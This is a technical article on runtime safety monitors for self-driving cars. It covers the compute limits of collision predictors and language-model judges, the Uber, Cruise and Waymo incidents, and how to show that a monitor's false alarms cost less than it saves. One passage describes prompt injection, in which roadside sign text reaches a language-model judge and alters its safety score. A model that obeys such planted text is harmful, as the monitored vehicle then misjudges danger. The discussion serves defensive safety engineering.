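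The whole model has about 25,000 parameters, which take up about 100 kilobytes at four bytes each. One prediction took 2.49 milliseconds on a server's main processor and 3.06 milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU). The GPU was slower because moving the data to it took longer than the calculation. A vehicle's processor may be slower than the server's, but it has 50 milliseconds between frames to make a prediction.

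Cheng and colleagues tested FusionMonitor with Baidu's Apollo driving system in a simulator, where the car drove on a highway as other vehicles cut in and crossed an intersection without a protected signal. FusionMonitor raised an alarm before all 25 highway collisions and 98 of the 99 intersection collisions. The median warning time was 4.2 seconds on the highway and 2.8 seconds at the intersection. An autoencoder that read the same messages missed 17 of the intersection collisions. A simple time-to-collision check detected none of the highway collisions and gave only 1.1 seconds of warning at the intersection.

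These warning times are much longer than the fractions of a second available in an emergency stop, but FusionMonitor also raised many false alarms. The reported precision and recall imply that it raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 highway runs that ended without a collision, and in 26 of 33 such runs at the intersection. It was set to raise false alarms in about 5% of safe frames, and a highway run had more than 400 frames, so most runs had at least one. Requiring three alarming frames in a row only reduced the highway figure to 39 of 50.

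At a stricter setting of 1%, FusionMonitor raised an alarm in 30 of the 50 harmless highway runs and 4 of the 33 harmless intersection runs, but it detected only 21 of the 25 highway collisions and 64 of the 99 intersection collisions. The time-to-collision check was no better at the intersection, where at the 5% setting it detected all 99 collisions but also raised an alarm in all 33 harmless runs.

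The long warning times are also partly due to false alarms. FusionMonitor learned to predict collisions up to three seconds ahead, yet half of its highway warnings came at least 4.2 seconds before the collision. Some of these may have been false alarms that happened to occur in runs that ended in a collision.

### Redundant perception

A vehicle can also carry a second perception system, ideally with different sensors and software, and compare the lists of objects that the two systems detect. For each nearby object in one list, the monitor checks for an object in a similar position in the other. Comparing 50 objects with 50 others takes only 2,500 distance calculations, so nearly all the computation goes into producing the second list.

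Monitoring a vehicle with a full second system can take a lot of computing. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured the computing in test cars from the robotaxi company Pony.ai over more than 200 hours of driving. Perception took 74% of the computer's total response time. A full second system would duplicate perception, the slowest part of the software, and would need its own processors to avoid delaying the first system.

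A simpler second system can check whether something is in the way without recognising what it is. Zhao and colleagues note that developers commonly use radar or sonar to verify the main system's conclusions. Raw laser measurements can serve the same purpose. Suppose each laser sweep contains 100,000 points. The monitor discards those on the road surface or outside the planned path, then checks whether the rest lie within the boxes around objects the main system has detected. A cluster of points outside every box means the main system has missed something. Even if the monitor discarded no points, comparing them all with 50 boxes would take only 5 million checks per sweep, and the points would occupy about 1.6 megabytes. This check can find a pallet on the road, but because it doesn't recognise objects, the monitor might also stop the car for a drifting plastic bag.

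### Language-model judges

Some newer driving systems use a single model that takes in camera images and produces both a written explanation and a trajectory. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested whether another model, called a judge, could detect trajectories that contradict the explanation. For example, the explanation might describe a lane change while the trajectory turns into the kerb.

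The driving model was NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, running in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives. It makes a new plan ten times a second, and each plan covers the next 6.4 seconds. The monitor takes one point of the trajectory every 0.8 seconds and writes the position, speed and acceleration at that point into a prompt with the explanation. The judge scores how well the explanation matches the trajectory, from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

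A second version of the monitor also uses a map. It finds the lane route that best fits the trajectory and adds the car's distance from the lane centre to the prompt. In one case, the explanation was that the car would move slightly left to avoid a trash bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Relative to the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, as the explanation described.

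Yu and colleagues evaluated the judges on 100 plans, nine of which people had labelled unsafe. They also tested a simple program that matches phrases in the explanation with labels for the car's movements. They did not time Claude Opus 5.5.

| Monitor | Judge | Median time | 95th percentile | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91 safe plans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | None | 0.0021 s | 0.0025 s | 2 | 20 |
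| Without lane data | Qwen3.5-4B | 27.2 s | 45.0 s | 6 | 44 |
| Without lane data | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.91 s | 12.7 s | 5 | 30 |
| Without lane data | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 5 | 28 |
| Without lane data | Jev 1.14 | 0.093 s | 0.161 s | 6 | 43 |
| With lane data | Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 s | 45.6 s | 7 | 32 |
| With lane data | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s | 12.3 s | 7 | 21 |
| With lane data | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 7 | 18 |
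| With lane data | Jev 1.14 | 0.102 s | 0.156 s | 7 | 38 |

To check every plan, a judge would need to finish each check within 0.1 seconds. With lane data, DeepSeek can check about one plan in 38 and Qwen one in 305. Qwen would typically give its verdict 24 seconds after the plan had ended. None of these judges ran on a vehicle computer. Qwen ran on a data-centre GPU, and Yu and colleagues reached DeepSeek and Jev over the internet, so the times for those two include network delays.

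Generating text takes most of the time. Qwen produces an average of 4,757 tokens, or pieces of words, for each verdict. Jev returns a probability for each of the five possible scores without generating text, and it almost keeps up with the driving model, but it raises more false alarms than DeepSeek or Claude.

A vehicle may not need to check every plan, because consecutive plans overlap by several seconds. Yu and colleagues also found that waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of Qwen's alarms that pointed to a real contradiction from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of contradictions it detected from 88% to 60%.

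Even a monitor that perfectly identified plans that contradict their explanations would misjudge the safety of some plans. According to the human labels, it would flag seven of the nine unsafe plans, but also 19 safe ones. The researchers had already removed 50 plans whose explanations were unreliable, for instance because they mentioned a vehicle that was not in the lane. A car would have to filter these out automatically.

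The test also included only nine unsafe plans. On another 15 unsafe plans, mostly from hazardous or unusual scenes, the judges with lane data flagged between 7 and 10. The safety checks that need less computing did worse. An autoencoder on the camera images flagged at most three of the original nine. A check for road users in the area the car could reach within two seconds flagged four of the nine, with 33 false alarms.

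### Why the average time is not enough

A monitor that is fast on average can still be late in dangerous situations. Zhao and colleagues found that the longest delays in Pony.ai's cars typically occurred in heavy traffic and near-accidents. Close, densely packed obstacles reflect more laser light, producing more data to process. In one near-accident, the car braked hard for an SUV crossing an intersection, and slightly slower perception would have led to a collision.

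Delays can also build up. The laser scanner delivered a new frame of data every 100 milliseconds. If processing each frame takes 120 milliseconds, the first result is ready 120 milliseconds after its data arrives, but the tenth takes 300 milliseconds because it has to wait for earlier frames to finish. Zhao and colleagues found that such overruns either happened a few times in isolation or continued for more than 100 frames, which is over ten seconds. A monitor that shares the processor with perception, or needs perception's results, will tend to be late in the same situations.

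SENTIL's rule checker avoids much of this problem because its workload hardly depends on the traffic. Its timing was the same on empty highways and at busy intersections, and it met all 612,000 deadlines in a two-hour road test. But this result does not rule out rare misses. If deadlines were missed at random, once every 40 minutes on average, there would still be a 5% chance of no misses in two hours. Engineers who need a guaranteed time limit have to analyse the longest path through the program and the longest possible wait for the processor.

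Programs on one computer also compete for memory. If perception is reading a lot of laser data, a monitor may have to wait for its own data even when it has a processor core to itself. The monitor can delay perception in the same way, which is one reason a monitor can cause accidents. A separate computer avoids this competition but must receive the data over a network. In *SENTIL*'s simulated drive, the average time from sensor measurement to detected violation was 2.1 milliseconds, about three times the median computing time.

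### Capacity, power and heat

NVIDIA's *Self-Driving Safety Report* gives the capacity of its DRIVE Orin vehicle chip as 254 trillion operations per second. The next generation, DRIVE Thor, which NVIDIA planned for 2025 vehicles, reaches 2,000 trillion. The two figures may refer to different kinds of operations, so their ratio is only a rough guide to the improvement.

FusionMonitor would use about 0.0002% of Orin's capacity at 20 predictions a second, even with a generous allowance of 25 million operations per prediction. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it generates. Qwen3.5-4B has 4 billion parameters and generates 4,757 tokens per verdict, so it would need about 38 trillion operations per verdict, or 380 trillion per second at ten verdicts a second. This exceeds Orin's entire capacity, even without counting the computation needed for driving.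 The model's parameters alone would occupy about 4 gigabytes, some 40,000 times as much as FusionMonitor's.

Thor would have enough computing capacity in theory, but it also has to read the model's parameters from memory for every token, which often limits speed more than the arithmetic does. Qwen produced about 156 tokens per second on a data-centre GPU, while checking every plan would require more than 47,000 tokens per second.

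More computing also uses more power and produces more heat. If a monitor needed an additional 300-watt processor, the processor would use 3 kilowatt-hours over a ten-hour shift, enough to drive an electric car about 15 kilometres at 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre. SENTIL's Raspberry Pi would use at most 0.04 kilowatt-hours over the same shift, enough for 200 metres. Nearly all of this energy turns into heat, and processors slow down when they get too hot. A monitor that meets its deadlines in cool weather may therefore miss them in hot weather, so engineers have to test its timing at high temperatures too.

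### What off-board computing makes possible

A data centre has fewer of these limits. NVIDIA reports that leading carmakers each use over 8,000 of its GPUs to develop and test autonomous vehicles. Even there, the largest models need too much computing to check every plan. An hour of driving produces 36,000 plans, and checking them one at a time with Qwen at 30.5 seconds each would take one GPU 305 hours. Checking one plan per second of driving would reduce this to about 30 hours, and processing several plans at once would reduce it further.

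Off-board analysis can also use later frames. Suppose a car recognises a pallet only when it is 10 metres away. Software in a data centre can start from that clear view and follow the pallet backwards through the recording, perhaps finding that it was already visible in the laser data at 60 metres, which would mean the car's perception system missed it for 50 metres. The software can also compare a pedestrian's predicted path with the one they actually took.

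A third advantage is that the computer can process the same few seconds many times. It can run a perception network a hundred times to measure its uncertainty, or repeat a scene with a different braking delay to see how close the car came to a crash. *SENTIL* uses repeated simulation to estimate the probability of failure in a collision-avoidance scenario that fails about once in 10 million runs. Random simulation would need about a billion runs to produce 100 failures. SENTIL instead copies the runs that come closest to a collision, drops the others and repeats the process. It then multiplies the fractions of runs kept in each round to estimate the probability of failure. This took 8.3 seconds on a data-centre GPU, compared with 4,200 seconds for random simulation on a conventional processor.

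Off-board computing can also improve the on-board monitor. After the initial training, Cheng and colleagues ran six more hours of simulation on each scenario, looking for situations that FusionMonitor predicted wrongly and retraining it on them. At the strict false-alarm setting, the share of dangerous frames it detected at the intersection rose from 25.2% to 48.4%. The search took place entirely off the vehicle, and the improved monitor needs no more computing on the road. To speed up the driving software, Zhao and colleagues similarly searched in advance for the best way to divide tasks between processors in different kinds of traffic. The car then only has to find the stored plan that best fits its current situation.

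### Which limits are likely to move

Better chips and smaller models should let vehicles run more of the computationally demanding monitors themselves. Autoencoders, image encoders and repeated runs of small perception networks mostly need arithmetic, which chips keep doing faster. Language-model judges could improve even more quickly, because much of their delay comes from writing text before they answer. Jev's times suggest that a model that skips this step could check nearly every plan, although it would still have to fit on a vehicle computer alongside the driving software.

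Some checks need later frames, which faster chips cannot provide. Faster chips alone will not reduce false alarms either. With lane data, Jev wrongly flagged 38 of 91 safe plans. At ten plans a second, that rate would mean about four false alarms every second, though the rate on the road could be quite different because the test scenes were more varied than ordinary driving.

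## How a monitor can make a vehicle less safe

A monitor that can stop a car might do so at the wrong moment. It can also delay the driving software, fail at the same time as the software it checks, or give an attacker a new way to interfere. Designers may also leave out other protections because the car has a monitor.

### Braking for no reason

Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart. The front car's monitor raises a false alarm, and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The driver behind starts braking equally hard 1.5 seconds later, when the front car has slowed to 6 metres per second and the gap has shrunk to 8.25 metres. Less than a second after that, the second car hits the first while travelling 9 metres per second faster.

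That reaction time is realistic. Exponent, an engineering consultancy whose analysis of a Cruise crash is appended to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, says most drivers respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead within 1.5 seconds.

If the front car had braked at only 2 metres per second squared, the driver behind would have had time to avoid it. But in the earlier example, a car braking this gently would hit the pallet 30 metres ahead at about 10 metres per second. Softening the response to make false alarms harmless also makes the monitor less useful in a real emergency.

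### Uber's delay before braking

On 18 March 2018, a test car with an ADS developed by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

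The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

For the next second, the software withheld emergency braking. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down towards her phone.

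After the delay, the software calculated that even its strongest permitted braking could not prevent the collision. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact and started to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 17.4 metres per second.

The emergency detection was part of the ADS, not a separate monitor, but like a monitor it checked for an imminent collision and triggered a correction. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the ADS detected the emergency. Braking immediately at the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 8 metres per second and the impact energy to a fifth.

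However, Uber had also limited how quickly braking could increase, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach that maximum. With this limit, removing the one-second delay would have cut the impact speed only to about 14 or 15 metres per second.

The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected more strongly to the rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, and found that this rule had increased the risk. Uber later phased out the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

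False alarms were a legitimate concern, though. In the 18 months before the fatal crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB gave no causes for these 25, so it is unclear how many, if any, followed needless braking.

### Interference between safety systems

The Uber car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for which system's command should take priority.

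Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 4.5 metres per second in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and left Volvo's system switched on.

A monitor that has to approve every command adds delay even when nothing is wrong. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of models that turn camera images and written instructions directly into a robot's movements, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that when milliseconds count, a safety check can take so long that a correct decision comes too late to help.

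### Cruise's wrong response to a real collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi was driving through an intersection in San Francisco when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at 8.3 metres per second, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. It moved off again almost immediately, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 3.4 metres per second.

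The second movement was a safety response. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), one subsystem both detected collisions and chose what the car should do next. Often the car would pull over out of traffic, but sometimes it would stay where it was.

The subsystem detected the collision but got the pedestrian's position wrong. It estimated her position from the objects the car had been tracking just before impact. By then, the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the tracking data placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision, whereas for a side collision it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on.

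A much simpler monitor, a check on wheel rotation, ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body was obstructing the car's motion, and one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The car treated this as a fault 5.8 seconds after the impact and stopped three seconds later. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres. The wheel check could not recognise a person, but it did not depend on the tracking that had lost her.

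Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety engineer, argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone is, including anyone underneath. He recommends a short wait for remote staff. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis blocking traffic may have influenced the design.

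Cruise changed its software so that the car would have stayed still in this situation. The company estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Judging whether pulling over is a good general rule also requires knowing how many crashes it prevents by getting damaged cars out of traffic.

### Shared failures and too much trust

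The Cruise collision detector failed because it depended on the same tracking as the rest of the car. This kind of shared failure is dangerous when designers count on the monitor.

Suppose a perception system misses one obstacle in 1,000. Its designers add a monitor that catches 99% of missed obstacles in tests, then switch to a cheaper perception system that misses one in 200. They expect the car to miss one in 20,000. But if the monitor and the perception system miss the same obstacles on real roads, the car will miss one in 200, five times as many as before the designers added the monitor.

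Uber similarly relied on a human monitor. Its one-second delay made sense only if the operator was watching the road and ready to brake. The NTSB cites consistent research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse at it as the system becomes more reliable. On the night of the crash, the operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

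About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Uber had also switched off Volvo's braking system and delayed its own, so the operator had to compensate for all three changes.

### A new target for attackers

If a monitor can stop a car, an attacker may be able to trigger it without breaking into any computer. A monitor that brakes for any unexplained cluster of laser points could stop the car for a cardboard box that someone pushes into the road. One that reacts to unfamiliar images might be triggered by a printed pattern on the back of a lorry. Li and colleagues survey attacks that include printed patches placed in a camera's view and "freezing" attacks, which leave a robot inactive.

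Monitors that use language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. The language-model judges described earlier read the driving model's explanation of its plan. An attacker could therefore put up a roadside sign whose wording might end up in that explanation and change the judge's score.

Designers can reduce the danger by limiting what the monitor can do. If it can read data and request braking but cannot steer or accelerate, an attacker who takes control of it cannot drive the car into someone, but could still stop the car on a fast road. A remote operations centre that can stop vehicles poses a larger risk, because one forged command could go to the whole fleet.

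### When many cars stop at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe. In a filing with the California regulator, Waymo said the car waits for an answer, which usually comes quickly.

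In this form of online monitoring, a person gives the verdict and the car waits for it. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked during smaller outages. This time its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and many of their requests came at once. The backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

Waymo had 829 vehicles operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. That is roughly two stops per vehicle.

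Accounts differ on how much harm this caused. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the regulator its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and another delayed firefighters on their way to the substation by several minutes. Both accounts could be true, since even a few obstructions can be serious.

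A simple model shows how quickly such a backlog can form. In it, 800 cars share 40 remote staff, and each request takes one minute to answer. If each car asks for help about every two hours, fewer than seven requests arrive per minute and almost nobody waits. If each car asks after every ten minutes of driving, the staff cannot keep up. The average wait settles at nine minutes, and half the fleet is standing still at any moment. With 80 staff, or half as many requests, most of the waiting would disappear.

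The real ratio of staff to cars was probably lower than in this example. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff, and Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 2,500 vehicles across several regions.

Waiting at an intersection may be a sensible fallback for one uncertain car, since other drivers can usually go around it. When hundreds of cars do it, they block the roads and each other. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff handle each car separately.

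Safety statistics for individual cars can fail to show the risk of many cars stopping at once. Consider a fleet of 800 cars in which each car stops for five minutes once every 100 hours. If the stops are independent, on average fewer than one car is stopped at any time. If a single event stops all the cars together once every 100 hours, each car stops just as often, but the city has 800 stationary cars for those five minutes.

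Cars in a fleet are likely to stop together because they share software, maps, remote staff and often a mobile network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the San Francisco outage also disrupted mobile networks. Nearby cars that stop when they lose their connection would then all stop at once. In Cyprus Mail, Koopman argued that after this failure regulators should require proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake.

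Companies can reduce the risk in several ways. Waymo began sending its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but people will also check fewer decisions. In the Cyprus Mail article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, instead called for backup remote operations. A company could also give cars a second fallback, such as turning into a quiet side street if nobody answers within a minute, but it would have to make sure that the cars did not all choose the same street.

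During the outage, Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

### Is offline monitoring free of these risks?

An offline monitor cannot brake the car, so a false alarm normally wastes some of an engineer's time rather than causing a collision. But offline monitoring can still make a vehicle less safe, because it needs a recorder on the vehicle and people make decisions based on the recordings.

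The recorder may share a network with the driving software. Four cameras and a lidar can produce about 309 megabits per second, as noted earlier. Suppose a car's network can carry 1,000 megabits per second, and the driving software normally uses 600. The network can then also carry a second copy of the sensor data to the recorder. But if the driving software needs 800 in heavy traffic, the total exceeds the network's capacity and messages start to arrive late. Engineers can give the recorder lower priority, but it will then lose data in the busiest situations, which are often the ones they most want to examine.

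A recorder can also affect driving when it fails. According to NTSB, a problem with data recording in Uber's test cars could make the ADS disengage suddenly and hand control to the operator. A driverless car with the same rule would have to stop. Such failures could plausibly cause harm, but neither NTSB nor Exponent blamed a recorder for the Uber and Cruise crashes.

Incomplete recordings misled people after the Cruise crash. Within minutes, the car sent a 14-second video that showed the collision but ended before the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's communications staff drafted a statement for reporters that night saying the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. A 45-second video that showed the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but staff were not notified until 6:28, after the rest of the car's data had finished uploading. By then, an engineering director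 had worked out from other data that the car had moved again.

The short video explains the confusion only in the first few hours. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but Cruise did not pause its entire driverless fleet until 26 October, more than three weeks later.

A log may contain no alarms because the monitor was switched off, so someone who only counts alarms could mistake a disabled monitor for evidence of safe driving. The Volvo module that records emergency braking contained no data from the Uber crash because the braking system was switched off. Recordings are also of little use if nobody looks at them. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors told NTSB that they rarely reviewed the videos, which could have revealed operators using their phones.

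Engineers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a complete log and make the software worse. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 requests for remote confirmation and finds that 990 were unnecessary and that staff prevented a mistake in the other ten. An update eliminates 900 of the unnecessary requests but also five of the useful ones. The next log shows far fewer requests, so the update looks like a success, although the cars now make five mistakes that staff would have prevented.

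Such an update can put the same fault into every car in the fleet. Companies can limit the damage by trying the update on a few cars first. Cruise installed its corrected collision software on test cars with human supervisors before it planned to resume driverless service. Such a trial can catch common faults but not very rare ones. Cruise expected its original fault to cause a serious collision at most once every 10 million miles, and 100 test cars each driving 100 miles a day would take 1,000 days to cover that distance.

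## How to show that a monitor does not reduce overall safety

A monitor that sometimes brakes for no reason can still be worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. The company installing it has to show this for a particular vehicle and ODD, because a monitor that makes one vehicle safer may make another more dangerous.

### The claim and its break-even point

The claim is that, on average, the vehicle causes no more harm with the monitor than without it. This rests on four premises. The monitor must catch enough dangerous failures, and its interventions must usually prevent the harm. Its false alarms must cost less than it saves, and it must not disturb the rest of the vehicle. Together, they give a condition for a net benefit:

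F × c × s × H > A × h + I

On the left, F is the number of dangerous failures per hour, c is the share the monitor catches, s is the share of those in which the intervention averts the harm, and H is the harm per failure. On the right, A is the number of false alarms per hour, h is the harm per false alarm, and I is the harm per hour from interference with other parts of the vehicle.

A dangerous failure, meaning one that would cause harm if nothing intervened, is much rarer than a wrong output. Kaakai and Raffi note that machine-learning models rarely exceed 99% accuracy. A network that is wrong 1% of the time and runs ten times a second produces 360 wrong outputs an hour, but most of them do no harm in a vehicle designed to tolerate single errors.

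Suppose a vehicle has one dangerous failure every 10,000 hours. Its monitor detects 90% of them and prevents the harm in 80% of those, so it prevents 72% of the harm. One false alarm in 200 causes a rear-end collision, which does a fifth as much harm as a dangerous failure, so the average false alarm is one-thousandth as harmful as a dangerous failure. If the monitor does not interfere with the vehicle's other systems, it reduces overall safety only if it raises more than 0.0001 × 0.72 × 1,000 = 0.072 false alarms per hour, or about one every 14 hours.

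The limit changes a lot with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption | Most false alarms per hour | Hours between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.072 | 14 |
| The monitor catches 60% of failures | 0.048 | 21 |
| Interference causes one extra failure every 50,000 hours | 0.052 | 19 |
| A false alarm is one-hundredth as harmful as a failure | 0.0072 | 139 |
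| The vehicle has one dangerous failure every million hours | 0.00072 | 1,389 |

In the original example, only about one alarm in 800 would be correct at the limit. The monitor could still leave overall safety unchanged because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed failure.

The last row shows that a monitor can become harmful when the driving software improves. If an update makes dangerous failures a hundred times rarer, the monitor has a hundredth as much harm to prevent, but it may raise as many false alarms as before. The company therefore has to repeat the calculation after major updates, even if the monitor has not changed.

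A monitor that removes only slightly more risk than it adds may not be approved. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes several ways to justify a remaining risk under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. One is a positive risk balance, which means that a system reduces risk overall. Another depends on whether further reductions are feasible. The monitor might pass the first test and fail the second, for example if an easily added radar check would halve its false alarms.

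The total also does not show who gets hurt. A monitor might save pedestrians but injure people in the cars behind, so the company should report results for each group as well as the total.

### From flagged frames to false alarms

Researchers often report false positives per frame, and a rate that looks low can mean many alarms on the road. At 10 frames per second, a vehicle processes 36,000 frames an hour. With a 5% false-positive rate, the monitor wrongly flags 1,800 of them. If each flagged frame makes the car brake, that is 25,000 times the limit of 0.072 per hour. To stay within the limit, the monitor could wrongly flag at most two frames in a million.

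A persistence filter reduces the number of interventions by waiting until several frames in a row are flagged. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of five false positives in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. With a five-frame filter, the car would brake wrongly about once every 90 hours, well within the limit. A four-frame filter would still allow about one false alarm every five hours.

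However, the fifth frame may arrive half a second after an obstacle appears, which would be too late to respond to the pallet in the earlier example.

A more serious problem is that errors in consecutive frames are not independent. If a shadow looks like an obstacle in one frame, it will probably look like one a tenth of a second later. Suppose the 1,800 flagged frames come in bursts that last two seconds on average, or 20 frames. That makes 90 bursts an hour. If a burst has a 5% chance of ending after each frame, about 81% of bursts last at least five frames, so the filter still lets through 73 false alarms an hour, about 1,000 times the limit.

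This effect can be large. With a filter of three frames, FusionMonitor, the collision predictor described earlier, still raised false alarms in 39 of the 50 harmless highway runs. If its errors had been independent, it would have done so in only two or three.

Engineers therefore need to count the interventions that a monitor would cause over whole drives, with the filter in place. They can also require two different sensors to agree, since a shadow that causes camera errors does not usually affect a laser scanner. But both methods can make the monitor miss real failures, so after adding them, engineers have to remeasure the share of real failures it catches.

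### Evidence that the monitor catches dangerous failures

To estimate this share, engineers can run the monitor on recordings in which perception is known to have failed, or add faults to a simulation. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs, because an input's familiarity does not reliably show whether it is safe. For example, an unusual advertisement beside the road may be harmless, while perception may miss an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary street.

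They also want the tests to include every threat that the safety analysis identified. A monitor can perform well on average and still fail completely on one threat. For a perception monitor, the threats could be familiar scenes that the network gets wrong, unknown kinds of objects, sensor defects and bad weather, familiar objects that look unusual, and deliberate attacks.

Engineers also need enough test cases to estimate how many failures a monitor misses. If it catches 29 failures out of 29, they can be about 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of failures, provided that the 29 are a random sample of those that happen on the road. At one failure every 10,000 hours, collecting 29 would take about 290,000 hours of driving. Engineers can simulate failures much more quickly, but they may overlook the same situations as the designers of the driving software.

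Measuring the false alarm rate takes much less driving. If no false alarm occurs in 42 hours, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.072 per hour. A hundred cars could drive those hours in 25 minutes. But the test hours need to cover the whole ODD, because driving on a sunny afternoon would reveal little about false alarms in rain.

### Evidence that the intervention helps

Even a correct alarm can lead to the wrong response, as when Cruise's robotaxi detected a collision and then pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. Engineers have to test the whole sequence from alarm to standstill, with realistic delays, worn tyres, wet roads and traffic behind.

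The fallback must also work without the component that failed. *Integration of AI Specifications into Design Standards*, by Hussain, Caritey and colleagues, recommends requiring autonomous shuttles and delivery robots to be able to make an emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre without any AI component that is needed for driving and has failed. Detecting a failed camera network does little for safety if the pull-over manoeuvre uses the same network to find the kerb.

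Under the requirements, a minimal risk manoeuvre should also normally aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared, which reduces the harm from false alarms. In the earlier rear-end example, the driver behind hit a car that braked at 6 metres per second squared. If the front car brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead, the same driver stops about 1.9 metres behind it.

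But at 4 metres per second squared, the car in the pallet example would hit the pallet at about 5 metres per second, even if the monitor detected it instantly. Hussain and colleagues allow for this by treating emergency manoeuvres, with decelerations above 5 metres per second squared, separately. A monitor could similarly brake gently on weak evidence and hard on strong evidence, but engineers would have to measure the false-alarm rate and the harm for each response.

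### Scoring the whole drive

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), by Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, defines three measures of a monitor's effect, each of which compares what happens to the vehicle under different conditions. At every moment, the vehicle receives a safety score, which is low if it hits someone, and a mission score, which is low if it makes no progress. The safety return S and the mission return M are the sums of these scores from the next moment to the end of the drive.

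If the subscript 0 means without the monitor, 1 means with it, and 2 means with perfect perception, the measures are:

- Safety Gain = average of (S₁ − S₀)
- Residual Hazard = average of (S₂ − S₁)
- Availability Cost = average of (M₀ − M₁)

The averages give more weight to situations that occur more often in the ODD. Safety Gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and Residual Hazard is what remains. Their sum is the hazard that perception errors caused before the monitor was added. Availability Cost is the progress lost because of the monitor.

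Guerin and colleagues applied the measures to a simulated car whose emergency braking relied on a pedestrian detector. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran the scene 53 times with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and noise.

They then scored the same monitor on how often it detected the network's errors, frame by frame, and separately on the number of collisions and the stopped time over each complete run.

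| Scoring method | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
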